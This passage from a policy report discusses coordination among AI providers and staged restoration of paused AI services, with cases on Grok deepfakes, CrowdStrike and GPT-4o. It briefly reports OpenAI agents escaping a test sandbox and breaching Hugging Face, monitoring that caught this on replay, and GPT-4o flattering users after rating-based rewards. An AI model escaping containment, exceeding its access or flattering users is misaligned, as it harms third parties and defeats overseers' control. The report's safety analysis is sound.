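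The six technology companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement and doesn't specify who will choose the outside auditors. The meetings could still be useful if the companies agreed on emergency contacts and a common format for reporting flaws.

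AI companies already share some information. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only publicly available ones. Lawfare suggests that they may have limited the tests this way for fear of regulators. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by collecting the models' answers. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, notes that the companies were unsure what they could legally share. In September OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so.

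None of these reports describes a regular exchange of data on harm to users. Companies have a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their models, but reporting that its chatbot hurts people could embarrass a company and help its competitors. A neutral body could collect incident reports, remove the names and warn every provider whose model might have the same fault.

### Grok's image tool and seven separate responses

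In January 2026, governments responded separately to the sexual deepfakes that people were making with Grok, the chatbot built into Musk's social network X.

| Date in January | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India | Gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images |
| 8 | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok, then opened a formal investigation on 26 January |
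| 10 | Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
| 11 | Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 | United Kingdom | The communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X |
| 14 | California | The attorney general opened an investigation, then sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January |
| Mid-month | Philippines | Blocked Grok |

X limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that no user would be able to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also promised to block the creation of such images in countries where they were illegal.

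The governments had no common plan, but together they probably helped bring about a change that affected users everywhere. Public anger and the threat of lawsuits may have mattered as much. The pressure could add up because a single company controlled the tool. If five companies had offered equally harmful image tools, each government might have acted against a different one, and users could have switched to the others.

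Acting separately also caused problems. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines cut off people who used Grok for ordinary questions, while the British and European investigations left the tool running. The three countries lifted their blocks on different dates over the following weeks. Reuters later found that Grok would still make some sexualised images of real people. If the regulators had agreed on a set of test requests, they could have checked X's promise in every country on the same day and told the company what it still had to fix.

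### Suppliers outside the agreement

Some suppliers will stay outside any agreement, such as foreign companies that refuse to join and people who run their own copies of open-weight models. Alaga and Schuett therefore wanted participating developers not to release the weights of their most advanced models. That commitment wouldn't bind anyone else, and it would deprive hospitals and other users of a backup they could run on their own machines.

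In 2023 they thought people were exaggerating the risk that a pause would let China catch up. They expected pauses to be short, US export controls to limit China's access to chips, and Chinese companies to have less incentive to build the most advanced models for fear of the Communist Party's reaction. The last reason now looks weak, because Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models. One of these models, GLM, gained users during the Fable 5 ban, though probably mostly for reasons other than the ban.

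According to Felstead, Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. This objection is stronger against a long pause in development than against a brief restriction on a service, because a competitor can't catch up much technically in a week, though it may win some customers permanently.

The effect of an incomplete agreement depends on who would switch to a provider outside it. Suppose members handle 90% of all use, and the outside providers' services have the same flaw. If the members stop and 20% of their use moves to outside providers, total use falls to 28% of its original level, so harm falls by 72%. This might happen when the people harmed are patients receiving bad medical advice. If the harm comes from attackers and 95% of the members' attackers switch, it falls by only 4.5%.

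Supporters of coordination have a good case when the danger is an accidental fault, since most people won't go looking for a chatbot that gives worse advice. If the danger is a skill that attackers want and can already get from a model they downloaded, sceptics have a better case, because a joint restriction would mostly inconvenience honest users.

In cases between these, coordination can give defenders more time. If only three large providers have a model that can find a certain kind of software flaw, and an open-weight model will probably match it in six months, defenders get up to six months to repair the most important software if all three restrict that skill. They will use the time better if the providers let vetted security teams keep using it, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models.

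## Restoring service in stages

Providers that have restricted a service eventually have to restore it or retire it. Even after thorough testing, they can't be sure how a repaired service will behave until people use it. A staged rollout limits the damage if the repair has failed, because only a small share of users get the service back at first.

### Evidence of a fix

Before the medical chatbot returns, its provider should be able to explain why the model gave dangerous advice. It should then rerun the conversations that went wrong and thousands of variations. It should also repeat its ordinary tests, because a repair can cause new problems. O'Brien and colleagues recommend involving outside testers. They would set an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and would consider retiring it if no repair was good enough.

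OpenAI tested its new safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that OpenAI would notice the same attack again, but weaker evidence that it would notice a different one, because it already knew what this attack looked like.

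An incident can also suggest tests that nobody had thought of. OpenAI's employees had limited access to a model designed for long tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's existing tests didn't cover. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access.

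When investigators can't find the cause, the provider may still be able to restore an earlier version of the service or restore it without the dangerous function. But a few weeks without incidents while the service is switched off are not evidence that the fault is gone.

### Who signs off

Someone other than the engineers who made the repair should check the evidence that it worked. The engineers understand the repair best, but they want it to have worked, and their company may be losing money every day. O'Brien and colleagues point to the COVID-19 vaccine trials that AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson paused after participants fell ill. In such a pause, an independent safety board investigates and recommends restarting, staying stopped, or restarting slowly with more testing. Regulators then accept the recommendation or ask for more information.

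An AI provider could divide the work similarly. The repair team would present its evidence, outside testers would try to reproduce the fault, and a senior person with no responsibility for sales would approve restoring the service. If a government had ordered the stop, its officials would also have to agree. Getting approval can be slow when several countries are involved. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

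### Why an order needs an end date

An order to slow or pause an AI service can outlast the reason for it if it has no end date, because it continues unless somebody acts. Officials also have a personal reason to keep it in place, since people will blame them if they lift it and the harm returns, but few will notice if it lasts a month too long. A fixed end date makes them review the evidence again and either justify extending the order or let it lapse.

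Users need to know when officials will review the order so that they can plan. A hospital with that date can decide whether to hire temporary staff or begin the long process of approving another supplier.

An order to pause or slow a service can expire automatically unless officials renew it, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, or it can continue until a scheduled review. Automatic expiry is better when the evidence is weak, because officials have to find more to renew the order. It is a poor choice for a model that has already escaped its operators' control, since a missed deadline could put the model back into use unrepaired. In that case, a review every few weeks with published reasons is safer. Either kind of order should state what the provider has to show before the service can return.

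### Who returns first

Critical users with no fallback need the service most, but a remaining fault could also hurt them most. A hospital in this position could get its triage tool back early if a nurse checks every recommendation. A hospital whose fallback is working well can wait until others have used the repaired tool.

The provider should choose the first group of ordinary users at random, because hand-picked customers may use the service quite differently from everyone else. For instance, Fable 5's sister model Mythos 5 returned first to approved US institutions, whose experience would reveal little about how a chatbot behaves with a lonely teenager. Users should stay in the same group throughout a stage so that the provider can detect harm that builds up over many sessions.

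The provider can restore functions in stages as well. An agent that only reads documents could return before one that makes payments, because people can correct a bad summary more easily than a wrong payment.

### How long a stage has to run

If a service has 10 million sessions a day and a fault harms someone once in a million sessions, a full release causes about ten cases of harm a day. A stage that restores 1% of sessions, or 100,000 a day, causes one case every ten days on average.

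Let *p* be the chance of harm in one session, here one in a million. If the sessions are independent, the chance that *n* sessions all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. When *p* is small, this is very close to e^(−*pn*). For a 95% chance of at least one case, the chance of none has to be 5%:

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

The natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996, so the provider needs about three million sessions. At 100,000 a day, that takes 30 days.

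The same equation shows what a provider can conclude from a stage with no cases. If *n* sessions have passed without harm, solving for *p* instead gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of harm after a period without a case. If the true rate were any higher than the bound, a period that long without a case would happen less than 5% of the time. After 30 days without a case at 1% of users, the bound is one in a million, so the service could still cause up to ten cases a day when everyone returns. To lower the bound to one case a day, the provider would have to run the 1% stage for 300 days without a case.

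Common faults appear much sooner. A fault that harmed someone once in 1,000 sessions would have a 95% chance of causing at least one case within 43 minutes at the same stage.

For a rare fault that investigators have already recorded, replay is much more efficient than waiting to see whether the fault recurs. Suppose the provider runs 3,000 varied versions of the conversations that used to go wrong, and the repaired model handles all of them safely. The rule of three puts its failure rate on such conversations below about one in 1,000. Harm from that fault would then fall from ten cases a day to no more than about one every 100 days, provided the variations resemble what users ask. The live stage is mainly useful for finding faults nobody has recorded, including any that the repair introduced.

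These figures assume that the provider learns of every case. If only one harmed user in ten reports the harm, the 1% stage must last 300 days instead of 30 for a 95% chance of at least one report.

### When reports arrive late

Small stages prevent harm because the provider usually takes some time after the first case to decide to stop, and the fault keeps harming people in the meantime. If the provider heard of every case immediately and stopped at the first one, the fault would harm one person whatever the size of the stage, and a larger stage would only reach that case sooner.

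The last column of the table assumes that each report takes 14 days to arrive.

| Share of sessions restored | Sessions a day | Time for a 95% chance of a case | Further cases before the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 30 days | 1.4 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 6 days | 7 |
| 25% | 2.5 million | 29 hours | 35 |
| 100% | 10 million | 7 hours | 140 |

The delay also makes a lack of reports less reassuring. After 30 days at 1%, only the sessions from the first 16 days have had time to produce a report. That is 1.6 million sessions instead of three million, which lowers the chance that the provider has heard of a case from 95% to about 80%. Reaching 95% would take until day 44.

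A provider that expands quickly can reach full release before it hears of the first new case. It might restore 1% of sessions for five days, 5% for the next five, and then all of them. The first ten days include three million sessions, as many as a month at 1%, but reports take two weeks, so none could have arrived by then. If the first case happened on day 8, the provider would hear of it on day 22, after 12 days of full release and about 120 more cases.

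How long harm takes to become visible depends on the type of harm. A software crash is visible within seconds, bad medical advice may take weeks to hurt somebody, and emotional dependence may take months to develop. Providers can detect problems sooner by looking for them themselves. Doctors could read a sample of the chatbot's medical conversations every day and recognise dangerous advice before anyone follows it.

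### CrowdStrike: a fault that a small stage would have caught

CrowdStrike is a US security company whose Falcon software watches computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers a file describing new attack techniques that made them crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company reversed the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

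The crashes occurred because the new kind of file could contain 21 fields, but the software on each computer supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files caused no trouble because their 21st field accepted anything, so the software never had to look up the missing value. One of the July additions required a specific match in that field, so the software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

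CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. But the company treated the files describing new attacks as configuration data and sent them out without these stages to respond quickly to new threats. It also trusted the files because its checker had passed them and earlier ones had worked.

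A staged release would have been almost ideally suited to catching CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024, because the fault was common and visible almost at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the company could have stopped there. Reversing the update prevented new crashes but didn't repair the machines that had already failed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days after the update.

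CrowdStrike now tests every such file and releases it to successively larger groups, which it calls rings, waiting and collecting data before each expansion. SecurityWeek reports that Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, described this system to a congressional subcommittee. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set separate schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or keep a particular version. The software can also detect repeated crashes and switch itself into a safe mode.

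AI providers could easily make the same mistake during an incident. An emergency filter or new instructions for a model can reach every user within minutes, even though the change may look like a minor setting. If the danger is too urgent for a staged release, the provider should at least test the change on its own staff for a few minutes and be ready to reverse it.

### GPT-4o: a stage that measured the wrong thing

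In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering. The model also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

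OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The users seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's automated tests also looked good. Some experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results from users.

None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company's written specification for its models had a section against it (Fortune, 2025). The A/B test could even have made flattery look like an improvement, since people often enjoy it. A rollout stage with ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

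The training may have had a similar weakness, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone, so it also matters that providers test the changes together.

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user ratings are good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' judgement, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The rollback was fast, partly because the previous version was still available. Removing GPT-4o altogether would have been much harder, as the protests in August 2025 showed.

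### Checks between stages

Before restoring service to more users, the provider should check that enough sessions have taken place and that reports from them have had time to arrive. It should measure the original harm directly and look for new kinds of harm. It also needs to ask testers and support staff whether anything seems wrong, and record their objections even if it decides to continue.

The provider should decide beforehand what would make it stop the service again. One confirmed recurrence of the original fault is probably enough, because it shows that the repair is incomplete. Complaints with several possible causes need a higher threshold. Suppose the users in the first stage normally average one complaint a day about medical advice. Chance alone would often produce two in a day but would produce five or more only about once in nine months, so five would be a sensible threshold.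 Staff could still investigate smaller increases without stopping the service.

When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it writes down why, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A provider restoring a service could use those conditions as its list of reasons to stop. It should also keep the earlier version running until the last stage is over, so that it can move users to that version if it stops.

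### What providers do in 2026

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its employees, and another before it reaches customers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves it unclear how often anyone outside the responsible team has to agree.

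OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted to give businesses time to deal with vulnerabilities. A gap of a few days is too short to reveal rare harm, but that wasn't its main purpose.

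Providers can now test more before the first live stage than they could in 2025. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations, with privacy protections, through a new model to estimate how it will behave after release. OpenAI says this has improved its estimates of risk. The method could reveal another update that makes a model flatter users, but only if someone checks the new model's answers for flattery.

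Deployers can also restore service in their own stages. OpenAI lets organisations restrict Astra to approved websites and desktop applications, then widen its access. A hospital restoring an agent could start with one department and require a person to approve every important action.

Most of these arrangements are for new models. The incident section of OpenAI's governance framework covers detection, investigation, repair and reporting, but sets no criteria for restoring a stopped service.

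### The cost of waiting

Restoring a service in stages delays its benefits to users, even if it is already safe. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Dario Amodei described the company's recent delays as costly. OpenAI objected that limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners kept it from developers, businesses and security professionals who could benefit from it.

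Under the earlier decision rule, an injury counts as $60,000, and each session without the restored service costs a user 1 cent if there is a good substitute. A 1% stage that runs for 44 days, long enough to allow for late reports, therefore costs users about $4.4 million. If the repair has failed, the stage prevents about 139 injuries, worth $8.3 million. The stage is worthwhile only if the chance of a failed repair is more than about half.

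A 5% stage would take 20 days and cost $1.9 million, so it is worthwhile if that chance is above about a quarter. If each case were a death valued at $6 million, a chance of one in 400 would be enough to justify the stage. Larger, shorter stages therefore often make more sense for moderate harms, while very severe harms can justify a long wait.

Users with no substitute lose the full 10 cents per session. For them, the 5% stage would cost $19 million, more than it could save by preventing injuries even if the repair had certainly failed. This is a good reason to restore service to critical users before the general rollout, with extra checks.

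### Who takes the first risk

People in the first stage take a risk, often unknowingly, that benefits everyone else. Each session is no riskier for them than it would be in a full release, and far fewer people are exposed. This justifies the risk fairly well if the provider chooses the first users at random, but not if the same people always go first or if the provider chooses a country where harmed users are unlikely to complain. Choosing such a country would also lengthen the reporting delay and make the stage less informative.

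Asking for volunteers addresses consent, but volunteers are probably more experienced than other users and may not run into the same problems. The provider could begin with volunteers and then add a random group, telling its members about the risk and letting them keep using the substitute. Some will refuse, and if all the cautious customers wait, the first stage will consist mainly of people who never changed the default setting. The provider also can't ask everyone who might be hurt, because the victims of a deepfake may not use the service.

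Getting access first can also be an advantage, because a company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can find its own weaknesses sooner or do more work. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes Sam Altman as accepting extensive safety testing but disliking "the idea of the government picking the customers." A regulator could address much of that objection by publishing the criteria for early access and letting any organisation that meets them apply.
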